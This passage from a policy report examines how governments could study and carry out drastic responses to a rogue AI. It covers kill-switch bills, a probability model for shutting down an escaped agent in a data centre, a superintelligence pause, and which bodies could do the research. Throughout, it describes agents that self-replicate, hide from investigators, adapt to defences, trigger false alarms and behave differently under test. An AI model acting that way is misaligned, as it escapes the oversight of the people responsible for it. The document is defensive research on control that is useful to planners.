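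Clark and colleagues also concluded that most of the influence usually came from the process around a report rather than from the published report itself. During that process, scientists, officials and others argued and learned from one another. Project Chariot fits this well. The full biological volume came out four years after the decision, so any influence the biology had must have come from people who talked about it while the work was going on.

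Stacy VanDeveer, working in the same research programme, found that acid rain assessments gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe largely because the political setting changed, while the assessments changed much less.

This reasoning can become circular, because it is easy to call a study legitimate and salient once it has changed policy, or to say it lacked something once people have ignored it. The researchers presented their ideas as propositions for others to test. Oliver and Pearce use the same three qualities in *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, written for the British Academy after the Covid-19 pandemic, but add that beliefs and values shape which evidence people see as relevant.

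### What went with influence

Five more specific conditions might explain why some studies of drastic options mattered more than others, but the six cases cannot establish whether any of these conditions made a difference. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, the six cases cover at most six of those combinations, and two of the cases have no outcome yet. The people who chose the cases also knew how the older ones had ended.

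A study should be easier to accept before money and careers depend on the option. Nobody had started digging the Alaskan harbour when the AEC gave it up, whereas the Pentagon had been building warheads for almost 40 years when it learned of nuclear winter. Clark and colleagues note that people ignore new information when they are firmly committed to their goals and to a way of reaching them. But Congress kept funding Golden Dome even though the Congressional Budget Office had priced it well before there was a working system. The commitment there was a presidential order, which came before most of the money. With solar geoengineering, early research made the option more respectable.

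A study is more likely to get a reply when someone is obliged to respond to it, though the reply may be a rebuttal. Congress set up the canal commission to advise on a real choice, so the people reading its verdict needed an answer. Weinberger had to answer for his department in a report to Congress, and he used the report to defend existing policy. Crutzen's essay on sulphur had no sponsor waiting for it, yet it may have done as much to start a field of research as any official assessment did to shape one.

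A single striking number can draw attention to a study. The $1.2 trillion estimate for Golden Dome made headlines at once, and Sagan's scenario of 100 megatons dropped on 100 city centres made nuclear winter easy to picture. Such numbers spread easily whether or not they are right, as the popular comparisons of hurricanes with bombs did. They also give critics something specific to attack, as Seitz did when Thompson and Schneider revised the estimated cooling. The canal commission had no striking number, but it changed the debate by calling nuclear excavation unproven.

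**Agreement among rival experts.** The Heritage Foundation, which supported missile defence, conceded that the physicists had done good physics and mostly objected to what they had left out. That probably avoided a long argument about lasers. In the nuclear winter debate, American and Soviet scientists, the National Research Council and the Pentagon all accepted the basic mechanism, but this had no known effect on war plans. The three geoengineering committees also broadly agreed, but the United States never set up the research programme that two of them had recommended.

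Several of the drastic options had a less drastic alternative. Backers of nuclear excavation could use ordinary digging, gas companies had hydraulic fracturing, BP had relief wells, and the missile defence office had interceptors. The evidence is mixed, however. The canal commission recommended a conventional canal that nobody built, although ships still had the old one. All three committees agreed that cutting emissions is a better answer to warming than reflecting sunlight, but interest in reflecting sunlight grew because emissions were not falling fast enough.

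An alternative seems to help when people already use it or are ready to. Of the five conditions, this one fits the four older cases best. The Pentagon did not believe it had a substitute for its nuclear arsenal, which may be why even an alarming finding changed so little. If that is right, the electromagnetic pulse could be hard to retire. Vermeer found it very unattractive but kept it in his layered strategy as an absolute last resort, because in his scenario there might be no better option left.

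### How a sound study can mislead

Vermeer assumed an AI that had spread, or soon would, across the world. A reader who misses that assumption could conclude that nobody can stop any AI, which he neither found nor tested. He states his scope clearly, but "only bad options" is much easier to remember than the scenario it applies to. Extreme assumptions can also discredit a good finding. Someone who dismisses the scenario of an unrealistically large nuclear war may also dismiss what the same scientists found about smaller ones.

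Studying a narrow question causes a different problem. The physicists' 1987 report on beam weapons left out interceptors, software and cost, so defenders of missile defence could accept all of it and still support missile defence. Critics could make the opposite mistake and cite the report as proof that no defence would work. Geoengineering has a similar problem, since the low cost estimates mostly cover the flights and nobody has worked out what the whole policy would cost.

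People also tend to hear "not yet" as "never". Neither the canal commissioners nor the physicists ruled out their technology for good, and both judgements would eventually go out of date. The shortfalls the physicists found in lasers in 1987 are not evidence about lasers in 2026. Other findings in the same report hardly age, such as that satellites are easy targets because they follow known orbits.

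The same sorting is useful for Vermeer's paper. The danger that other nuclear powers would retaliate does not depend on the state of technology, and will probably be as great in ten years. His judgement that counter-AI tools are highly speculative dates from November 2025, and AI is improving so fast that this part of the paper may need redoing soon.

Conversely, people can take "possible" to mean "ready". In the headline of its 2009 press release, the Royal Society said that geoengineering could be "our only hope", although the academics were mainly asking for research.

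### The two AI cases as of December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, there is no public evidence that any of these AI studies has changed a law or a government's emergency plan. The documented effects are small. Vox covered Vermeer's paper for general readers, and Gruetzemacher, who had reviewed it, published a fuller plan of his own. The British government's reasons for refusing a kill switch in September slightly resemble Vermeer's, but there is no evidence that the paper influenced them.

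Governments have meanwhile acted without waiting for studies. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The company could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by Alan Rozenshtein on the legal website Lawfare. Rozenshtein complained that the government had enormous power over leading models and no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it. The order relied on export control law and came six weeks before the House kill-switch bill and more than four months before the Brown University study. The episode suggests that officials can get a cooperative company to withdraw its models quickly. It is weak evidence of whether they could stop a model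 running on somebody else's machines, the case that worried Colgan and colleagues.

The House bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress begins in January. On 18 November House Democrats, who will control the House in the new Congress, elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post. His new post and his party's majority will probably help the bill more than any study could.

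The November argument over AI bills was also largely about a different question, whether federal rules should override state rules. Lieu would accept a federal minimum but not a federal maximum. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill introduced the same day as his, would originally have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors has since proposed letting states keep stricter laws. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's training and internal use, which Lieu's bill may not cover. That power would close one of the gaps that the Hugging Face breach exposed. But both bills date from July, so studies published in the autumn cannot have influenced their original text.

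After refusing a kill switch in September, the British government proposed an amendment on 19 October to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that what is probably the same clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. These are powers to detect trouble, the first step in the Brown University ranking, and fall well short of Sobel's power to shut down data centres. The summer's incidents are a likelier cause of the amendment than the Brown study, which came out nine days after it.

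The clearest sign of influence would be a change in the wording of the House bill. If a committee extended the bill to data centre landlords or internet carriers, or required drills, the autumn studies would be a plausible source. The committee's hearings and reports might show whether members had used them.

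## What a feasibility study of a drastic AI response should contain

The 2025 and 2026 studies each leave out something an official would need before ordering a drastic response to a rogue AI. Vermeer assumed that the authorities had already recognised the threat, and Colgan and colleagues considered only what American officials could do. A fuller study would ask the five general questions about one action, in enough detail for someone to find and fix the weakest point. It would have twelve parts, roughly in the order events would happen.

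1. The scenario and the AI's abilities. The study should state what the AI is doing, what it runs on and how capable it is, with a low, a middle and a high case. A single extreme case, like Vermeer's, is not enough. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, treat loss of control as a matter of degree, which gives a study a natural way to choose its cases.
2. Detection and the threshold for acting. The study has to say who would notice and how much evidence is enough. "Serious concern" is a poor threshold, because two officials will read it differently. "The agent opened accounts without permission and kept running after a stop command" is much better.
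3. Locating the system. Investigators could use chip sales, cloud bills and network records. The way to find out how well this works is to hide a harmless program on rented machines and time the search. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, says that no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.
4. Time. The study adds up the hours that each step takes and compares the total with the hours the AI needs to set itself up elsewhere. It should use the times for a bad night, when the right person is asleep.
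5. Legal authority. For each action, lawyers should name the statute, the official who holds the power and the ways a company could contest the order. CNAS (2025), the think tank that proposed chips with expiring licences, found that the federal government's AI Action Plan leaves open questions about authority.
6. Execution by named people. "The operator disconnects the site" hides a lot. Someone has to answer the phone, believe the caller, hold the right keys and know which cable to pull. Since AI can imitate voices, the technician needs a way to check that the order is real.
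7. Collateral harm. The study should list everyone else who depends on the same building or network and estimate the harm hour by hour, because a hospital that can manage without its records for one hour may not manage for a day.
8. Reactions of other states. For a single data centre this might take a page, and for an electromagnetic pulse it would take up most of the study. Some governments have already begun to plan. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, so there may be Chinese officials whose job is to take the call.
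9. Checking that it worked. Silence is weak evidence. Suppose there is an even chance that a copy survived, and that a surviving copy would give itself away in any given week with a chance of 10 per cent. After eight quiet weeks the chance that a copy is still out there has only fallen from 50 to 30 per cent.
10. Recovery. Somebody has to decide when to reconnect, in what order and from which backups. Gruetzemacher's warning about dormant copies means that this decision may be harder than the original one.
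11. Milder steps. The study should run the same scenario with the developer suspending the agent's accounts, or the data centre disconnecting one customer voluntarily. A drastic step is worth only what it adds to these.
12. The cost of a false alarm. Officials will sometimes act against an AI that was doing nothing wrong, and the study should estimate how often and at what price.

The second part is the least developed. In a July 2025 report on preparing for loss of control, RAND found no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to it or which warning signs were best. Companies' published safety frameworks also set no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection depends mostly on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in a test. Outsiders can modify and run openly available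 models with hardly any oversight.

RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition and detection criteria, that governments consider making incident reports mandatory, and that developers write and practise escalation procedures. These recommendations are sensible, but agreeing on criteria is the difficult part. A study of one action could make more progress because it only has to specify what evidence would justify that action.

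### One agent in one data centre

Suppose an AI agent has escaped its operator's control and is running on rented machines in a single data centre. The company that developed it cannot reach it, so officials want to order the data centre to disconnect the machines and switch them off. All figures in the next two tables are guesses, chosen to illustrate the method.

The first column of chances treats all agents alike. The last two assume that half the agents are careless and don't hide, while the other half are evasive and do. For each step, the chances in these two columns average to the figure for all agents.

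| Step | Hours | All agents | Careless agent | Evasive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices | 6 | 80% | 95% | 65% |
| Officials decide to act | 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Investigators find the data centre | 12 | 70% | 95% | 45% |
| Officials obtain a lawful order | 24 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Staff disconnect the machines and switch them off | 2 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The agent has no working copy elsewhere by then | | 50% | 80% | 20% |
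| Everything goes right | 48 | 16% | 42% | 3% |

If the steps are independent, the chance of success for all agents is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.16

No single step looks hopeless, and the order still fails about five times in six.

The last factor depends on time. The response takes 48 hours, and the example assumes that half of all agents would have a working copy somewhere else by then. Copying the model may take only minutes, but the agent also has to get into other machines with suitable chips. If half of them could do that in 12 hours, the chance of acting in time would be one half to the fourth power, or about 6 per cent, and the whole order would succeed only 2 per cent of the time. A delay in noticing also lowers the chance. If two weeks passed before anyone noticed, the chance that no copy existed would be below 1 per cent, and a quick court order would make little difference.

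To find which step is most worth investing in, the study should estimate the effect of halving both a step's chance of failure and the hours it takes, for each step in turn.

| Step improved | All agents, steps independent | Evasive agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 3% |
| Noticing | 19% | 5% |
| Deciding | 19% | 4% |
| Finding the data centre | 21% | 7% |
| Obtaining the order | 22% | 6% |
| Carrying it out | 17% | 4% |
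| All five | 42% | 21% |

For agents in general, improving the legal order helps slightly more than improving any other step, because it is the slowest. It is probably also the cheapest to improve. If data centres' contracts allowed them to disconnect a customer within an hour of an official request, and this worked nine times in ten, the overall chance of success would rise from 16 to 25 per cent, a larger gain than from any of the halvings. Against an evasive agent, improving the search for the data centre helps most, but officials would still fail four times in five even with all five improvements.

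### Why the steps are not independent

Multiplying the chances of success at each step assumes that the steps are independent. In the example they are not, because an agent that hides well from its operator also tends to hide well from investigators and to copy itself early. Averaging the success rates for careless agents (42 per cent) and evasive ones (3 per cent) gives about 22 per cent, compared with 16 per cent from simple multiplication. The average is higher because the easy cases are easy at every step. But neither kind of agent has a success rate near 22 per cent, and planners who saw only that figure would be far too confident about the evasive agents, which worry them most.

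Backups, by contrast, help less when their failures are linked. Suppose officials have two ways of reaching a data centre, each of which fails one time in five. If the failures are independent, both fail 4 per cent of the time. If a common cause, such as a dead telephone network, disables both in 15 per cent of emergencies, both fail about 15 per cent of the time, even though each still fails one time in five.

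Engineers can often estimate common causes of failure from past accidents, because hazards such as floods don't adapt to defences. An adversary that adapts can cause failures at several steps at once, as Colgan and colleagues warned, and it can change its behaviour once it learns how the response works, which moves cases from the careless column to the evasive one. It can also react during the response. For example, a search that gets close may alert it and prompt it to leave, so that success at one step causes failure at the next. Strengthening one step may lead it to exploit another, so the second table probably overstates the benefit of any single improvement.

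A study should therefore report the chance of success against the most capable opponent it considers plausible, as well as the average. It should also treat its figures as temporary, since next year's agents may be better at evasion than this year's.

### How much evidence is enough

The same figures give a threshold for acting. Acting is worthwhile, in expectation, when

p × s × H > C

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, s is the chance that the response then works, H is the harm it would prevent and C is the collateral harm, which people suffer whether the alarm is real or not. The threshold for p is therefore C / (s × H).

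In the example, once officials have decided to act, the remaining steps all succeed about 25 per cent of the time. If switching off the machines costs other people $20 million and the agent would otherwise do $1 billion of damage, the order is worthwhile when the alarm has at least an 8 per cent chance of being real. With all five improvements, the remaining steps would all succeed about 51 per cent of the time and the threshold would fall to 4 per cent, so officials could act on weaker evidence.

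Most alarms may fall well short of even this seemingly low threshold. A monitor that watches 1,000 data centres and raises a false alarm at each on one day in 10,000 would produce about 37 false alarms a year. If there is one real incident every two years and the monitor catches 80 per cent of them, only about 1 alarm in 90 is real. Officials who acted on every alarm would do more harm than good. A second check that dismissed 95 per cent of the false alarms and kept 90 per cent of the real ones would raise the share of real alarms to about 16 per cent, comfortably above the threshold. The hours this check takes belong in the first table.

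The formula leaves out some effects of false alarms. Officials who have twice shut down the wrong customer will hesitate the third time, and a rogue AI or a human enemy could set off false alarms to make them hesitate. The formula also works badly when the possible harm is enormous. If H is the end of civilisation, even a tiny p seems to justify almost anything, including an electromagnetic pulse that is itself a catastrophe. In such cases a study should compare the drastic option with other ways of reducing the same danger, because it will nearly always look better than doing nothing.

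### A pause or a ban

The hard part of a negotiated pause is getting many companies, and eventually other countries, to hold back for years from something they want to do. There is no escaped AI to outrun, so verification and evasion matter more than speed.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, shows what a study would have to cover. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. Companies would then need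 a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

The bill is unlikely to pass in the present Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), although several employees of AI companies have endorsed it. In a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, want the department to monitor advanced systems at every stage, and to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. An implementation study would have to estimate the inspectors, money and months this would take, which the summary does not do.

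The first problem would be the definition. The bill also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including possessing or funding one. One trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate such research, so the bill would seem to outlaw systems already in use. Casar has said that it would not pause all AI, and in November he suggested a narrower bill against AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. But if the literal reading is right, the department's first job would be withdrawing products that businesses rely on. A study could easily test the wording by giving several evaluators the same ten existing systems and counting how often they disagree about whether the ban covers them.

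Evasion needs some arithmetic. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip launched in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. Reaching 10²⁵ operations would then take

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds

or about 290,000 chip-days. That is 10,000 chips for a month, or 1,000 chips for nearly ten months. The small version would fit in an ordinary data centre.

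Although delay helps the AI in an emergency, it helps inspectors during a pause if they know where to look. If a monthly visit has a 20 per cent chance of exposing a hidden run, nine visits have a 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87 per cent, chance of exposing the ten-month run. If inspectors know about only half of the places where the run could be, the chance falls to about 43 per cent, because repeated visits don't help when the building is missing from their list. An accurate register of chips would therefore help more than extra inspections. Insiders may also help, since a large training run involves many people. RAND's recommendations to track computing resources and protect whistleblowers were meant for loss of control, but they would also help enforce a pause.

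A fixed threshold also becomes less effective over time. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, a system that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take an eighth of that in three years, and developers could build it legally. The bill's list of traits partly solves this problem because it covers systems based on what they can do, however little computing their training took. But inspectors would find traits harder to check than computing, so they would need both tests.

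Penalties of up to 20 years in prison may deter managers who expect to be caught, but they have little force against foreign developers. The bill directs the department to work with the State Department to pursue international agreements. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. A study should estimate the effect of the pause with and without one. Prospects for an agreement were discouraging in September, when President Trump repeated at the United Nations his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

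Another critical assumption is that the pause would end. Becoming "fully staffed" depends on money from Congress and on an administration that wants to fill the posts. An administration that liked the pause could prolong it by leaving them empty. A study should estimate how long staffing would take and describe what would happen if it were never completed.

### Methods and their limits

**Engineering tests** can show whether the equipment does what the plan requires. A data centre's staff could disconnect one room at night, with a harmless program standing in for the agent, and check whether any connection survives. However, a harmless program does not resist. Researchers can test against a model that does resist in a sealed laboratory, but they will see only the tactics that current models can use.

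**Drills** measure how long people take and how often they fail. If ten drills in a row succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it is below 5 per cent would take 59 successes in a row. Planners will rarely get that many, so each drill should record the time taken at every step as well as whether it passed. People also answer the phone faster in the week of a drill, so the recorded times will probably be shorter than those in a real emergency.

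**Legal review** should include drafting the order and arguing it before a retired judge, who can say what evidence would be missing. The review cannot give certainty, because American federal courts don't rule on hypothetical cases and so could not give a binding answer until there was a real order.

**Economic modelling** estimates the collateral harm. Modellers can use records of past power cuts and cloud failures, but those were mostly short, and customers expected the service to come back, so estimates for a week-long shutdown are much less reliable than estimates for one lasting an afternoon.

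**Crisis exercises** show what decision-makers would ask for and where they would disagree. Smith and colleagues ran RAND's two-hour "Robot Insurgency" exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The players acted as the senior officials who advise the president on national security. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own did it. The agents have spread worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

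The players' choices depended above all on whom they blamed. An attack by China would be an act of war and might call for moving forces towards Taiwan. A terrorist attack would call for a broad coalition, preferably including China, and a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. The United States could not do all of these at once. The players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Officials can take such steps before the investigation is finished.

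In all four sessions the players doubted that the government could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale, and they wanted ways to switch off only the riskiest. They asked for a prepared back channel to Beijing, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and some means of attacking the rogue agents, with suggestions ranging from isolating one data centre to using an electromagnetic pulse. In two sessions the players could not agree on whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines themselves.

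An exercise like this cannot show whether any of the requested tools would work, so engineers would have to find that out separately. Players also already knew that AI agents were responsible, which might take the longest to establish in a real emergency. Analysts filled 33 of the 50 places across the four sessions, and current or former senior officials filled only seven. The sessions are hard to compare because the mix of players varied so much and the designers adjusted the scenario between runs. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players may be able to identify the attacker quickly, or may get ready-made response plans to criticise. Comparing those runs with the first four could show which preparations change what officials decide.

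## Who could carry out such studies

Several parts of a good study, such as hiding a harmless program on rented machines or disconnecting a room of a data centre at night, need help from companies that have no duty to give it. Who does the work therefore matters about as much as the method. Candidates can be judged on five criteria: whether they can get facts from AI companies, data centres and electricity utilities; whether they employ people who understand those facts; whether they are independent of those who gain from a particular answer; whether anyone has to respond to their findings; and whether they can handle secret material. No existing body meets all five, although a small office in Congress once did fairly well on most of them.

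### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, concluded that the main motive was to get technical advice from outside the executive branch. One supporter, Representative Chuck Mosher, complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set the office's policies. Committee chairs and the board could request studies. Federal departments had to supply information the office asked for, and the board could issue subpoenas by majority vote.

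Contractors and outside experts did much of the Office of Technology Assessment's research. Its reports set out options without recommending one, and the office sent them to Congress and the public at the same time, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* By 1995 it had about 200 staff and a budget of $22 million (the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*), and had produced some 750 assessments and shorter papers.

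The most serious charge of bias against the office concerned its work on missile defence. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defence secretary, wrote a sceptical paper for the office on the Strategic Defense Initiative. The Heritage Foundation accused some of the office's staff of trying to discredit the programme, and said the paper had disclosed highly sensitive information. Experts from the missile defence office and Los Alamos questioned the paper's accuracy. The office's director, John Gibbons, asked three analysts to review it, and they advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage replied that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence. In 1987 the Physical Society's panel found that beam weapons were very far from ready, which supported Carter's scepticism.

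The most common criticism was that the office was slow. A full assessment could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Committee on Science, said that reports often arrived well after the decision had been made. Slowness would matter less in a study of an emergency that has not happened yet, but a bill can still pass or fail within months.

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut congressional staff. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill, admitted that the office had "done a good job" but argued that other agencies and the National Academy of Sciences could do the same work. The House voted to move the office's functions to the Congressional Research Service, but the move never happened after a Senate committee objected that it would harm the Service. The office closed at the end of September 1995. Until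 that election, Democrats had controlled the House throughout the office's existence, and a board split evenly between the parties had not convinced Republicans that its studies were neutral.

Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a board. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) notes that a few lawmakers try to revive it every couple of years. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for the office, but the final bill left the money out.

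### What Congress uses now

Most of the office's role slowly passed to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO began with a trial study of biometric border checks in 2002 and set up a dedicated science team in 2019. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Williams Brown, 2026) lists 44 technology assessments finished or under way since then. Eight are about AI, in areas such as drug development and cybersecurity, and none is about stopping an AI that has escaped control. Requests and mandates from Congress take up at least 95 per cent of GAO's resources, so a committee would probably have to ask for such a study.

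GAO is the best able to get a reply. Federal agencies must tell Congress in writing what they will do about GAO's recommendations, and by August 2025 they had carried out about 84 per cent of the more than 4,000 it had made on cybersecurity since 2010. GAO could ask whether the Homeland Security Department has an up-to-date list of data centre operators, and ask again the next year. But its right to see private companies' records is much weaker than its right to see those of federal agencies.

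GAO's independence is now in dispute. GAO has accused the Trump administration of breaking budget laws, and the White House budget office has answered that GAO has no authority over it. GAO's longtime head retired in 2025, and in November 2026 President Trump chose Eric Ueland, the budget office's deputy director, to replace him for a 15-year term. The last search took a congressional commission more than a year, but this time members had 24 hours to find candidates, and top Democrats called the process a "sham" (Heckman, 2026, *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader*). Ueland has promised to oversee the administration he helped to run, saying "I'm not here as a plant", but his confirmation was uncertain in late November (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*). The long term is meant to make the head of GAO independent of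 whoever is president, but it has the opposite effect if the first choice is partisan.

GAO's funding is also uncertain. A House committee proposed in May to cut it by 25 per cent, while the Senate's November draft would raise it by nearly 6 per cent, to $860 million (Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). Even with the increase, GAO expects its staff to fall to 3,210, a tenth fewer than in 2024.

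The Congressional Budget Office had 274 staff in March 2026 and expected to fall to about 268, according to CBO's *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations* (2026). It estimates the cost of nearly every bill before a floor vote, so it could estimate the cost of a new AI department or a requirement to build shutdown controls. Judging whether a shutdown would work is mostly outside its job. It spent months waiting for a briefing on the Golden Dome missile defense system, which suggests it would struggle to get facts from a reluctant official, let alone a company.

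### The government AI centres

The US centre that tests AI models began as a safety institute, was later called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff know how to test models, an expertise few other public bodies have. But it has only $10 million a year and no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned in July after three months.

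CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and officials have asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear its findings could be softened to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers. In June, the House science committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but would not by itself require it to publish.

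The UK AI Security Institute has a budget of about $80 million a year, roughly eight times CAISSI's, which would pay for realistic tests of whether a model resists being switched off. The institute has relied on companies agreeing to let it see their models, although the inspection powers that ministers proposed in October could change that. It would be well placed to test whether a kill switch works, but the government it belongs to has already refused one, and a body inside a government department would find it hard to criticise that decision.

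### Academies, laboratories and universities

The National Academies are private bodies whose 1863 charter requires them to investigate any scientific question that a government department puts to them. They can recruit almost any expert and have long experience of secret work. Their committees usually aim for one agreed recommendation, but the engineer Jon Peha has argued that members of Congress often want a trustworthy account of their options instead. The Academies can be slow. Congress ordered their latest review of nuclear war in 2020, and they published it in 2025.

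The National Academies are also smaller than they were. In 2025 the loss of federal contracts put up to 250 jobs at risk (Wadman (2025), in *National Academies, staggering from Trump cuts, on brink of dramatic downsizing*), and a reorganisation could eliminate up to a fifth of their advisory boards. The National Academies (2025) said the reorganisation followed a year of planning and would make them "more streamlined, more nimble". By August 2026 their federally sponsored work had shrunk and the administration was threatening their funding (Zhang (2026), in *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding*).

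National laboratories such as Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia have secure buildings, large computers and staff with clearances, so they could run an escaping model in a sealed network. They would also be the natural place to test whether an electromagnetic pulse damages servers. Their record on independence is mixed. Livermore promoted nuclear excavation and then had to help judge it, but a Livermore team later produced some of the more even-handed work on soot. A laboratory is probably a safe choice if it has no product to sell in the area under study.

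JASON, a group of a few dozen academic scientists, has advised the American government on defence problems since 1960, mostly through secret summer studies. Its members choose their own successors, which protects the group from political appointments. But it needs a sponsor, so when the Pentagon office that held its contract dropped it in 2019, the agency that runs the nuclear weapons programme had to take over. Presidents can also dismiss official advisory committees. The Trump administration has dismissed hundreds of expert advisers since 2025 (Riddle (2026), in *Trump cuts to science advisory boards have long-lasting consequences, researchers say*).

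University researchers can publish what they like without having to answer to anyone, but no one is required to respond to them. Peha complained that their work rarely arrives when Congress needs it. The Brown University study was an exception, coming out while the House bill was still in committee. But it had to rely largely on public information, and few universities can store secret files or get a whole team cleared to read them.

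### The AI companies

AI developers know more than anyone else about how their models run, where the copies are and who can stop them, so a study of voluntary shutdown would be mostly guesswork without them. But if a company found that its own off switch was unreliable, regulators would have a reason to act against it. An outsider should use the company's data to check claims such as OpenAI's statement that its new alarm would have caught the Hugging Face breach a day early. Companies do sometimes publish bad news about themselves, as Anthropic did with the tests of its monitoring. By August 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the government's testing centre more money and support.

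The ratings below are judgements about late 2026, and the next budget or appointment could change some of them.

| Body | Facts from companies | Technical skill | Independence | Does anyone have to reply? | Secret material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Weak, but good for federal agencies | Moderate | Strong by design, now in doubt | Yes, federal agencies | Yes |
| Congressional Budget Office | Weak | Strong on cost | Strong | No, but Congress uses its estimates | Yes |
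| CAISSI | By agreement | Strong but very small | Weak at present | No | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | Strong | Part of the government | No | Yes |
| National Academies | By invitation | Strong | Strong, but short of money | Rarely | Yes |
| RAND and similar centres | By invitation | Strong on policy, thinner on engineering | Depends on the funder | Rarely | Yes |
| National laboratories and JASON | Limited | Strong | Depends on the sponsor | Rarely | Very good |
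| Universities | Weak | Varies | Strong | No | Seldom |
| AI companies | Full, for their own systems | Very strong | None | No | Their own secrets |

### Who pays

RAND has long run government-funded research centres, including ones for the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. It funds its work on rogue AI itself, partly from philanthropic gifts. This let Vermeer study options that no department had asked about, but it also means that no official has to read the result.

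Philanthropists who fund this research tend to be worried about AI already. They could influence the results through the choice of questions, without changing any findings. A study limited to an AI that has already spread across the world, for example, is likely to produce alarming answers. Such donors would welcome Vermeer's emphasis on prevention, but that doesn't make it wrong, and the physical obstacles he found don't depend on who paid for the study. RAND routinely says that its donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. Letting someone else choose the scenarios, including a few mild ones, would be a more convincing safeguard.

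Company funding raises the opposite worry, because AI developers and data centre owners would gain from a finding that existing controls are good enough or that new ones would cost too much. They may also offer free computing or access to a model, and researchers who want to keep that access have a reason to soften their criticism.

Studies can be more credible when funders with opposed interests share the cost. From 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry provided most of the funding for the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. Industry had attacked a Harvard study that linked fine particles to early deaths. The institute's reanalysis in 2000 largely confirmed the study, and the joint funding made it hard for either side to dismiss the result as biased in the other's favour.

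Such studies would be cheap enough to be practical. In its last full year, the Office of Technology Assessment had a budget of $33.4 million in 2019 dollars. It produced about 35 assessments and papers a year on average, so each cost very roughly $1 million, with full assessments costing more and short papers less. Drills in working data centres would add to the cost. Even a $10 million study would cost less than one day of planned spending on Golden Dome.

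### Ways to organise a study

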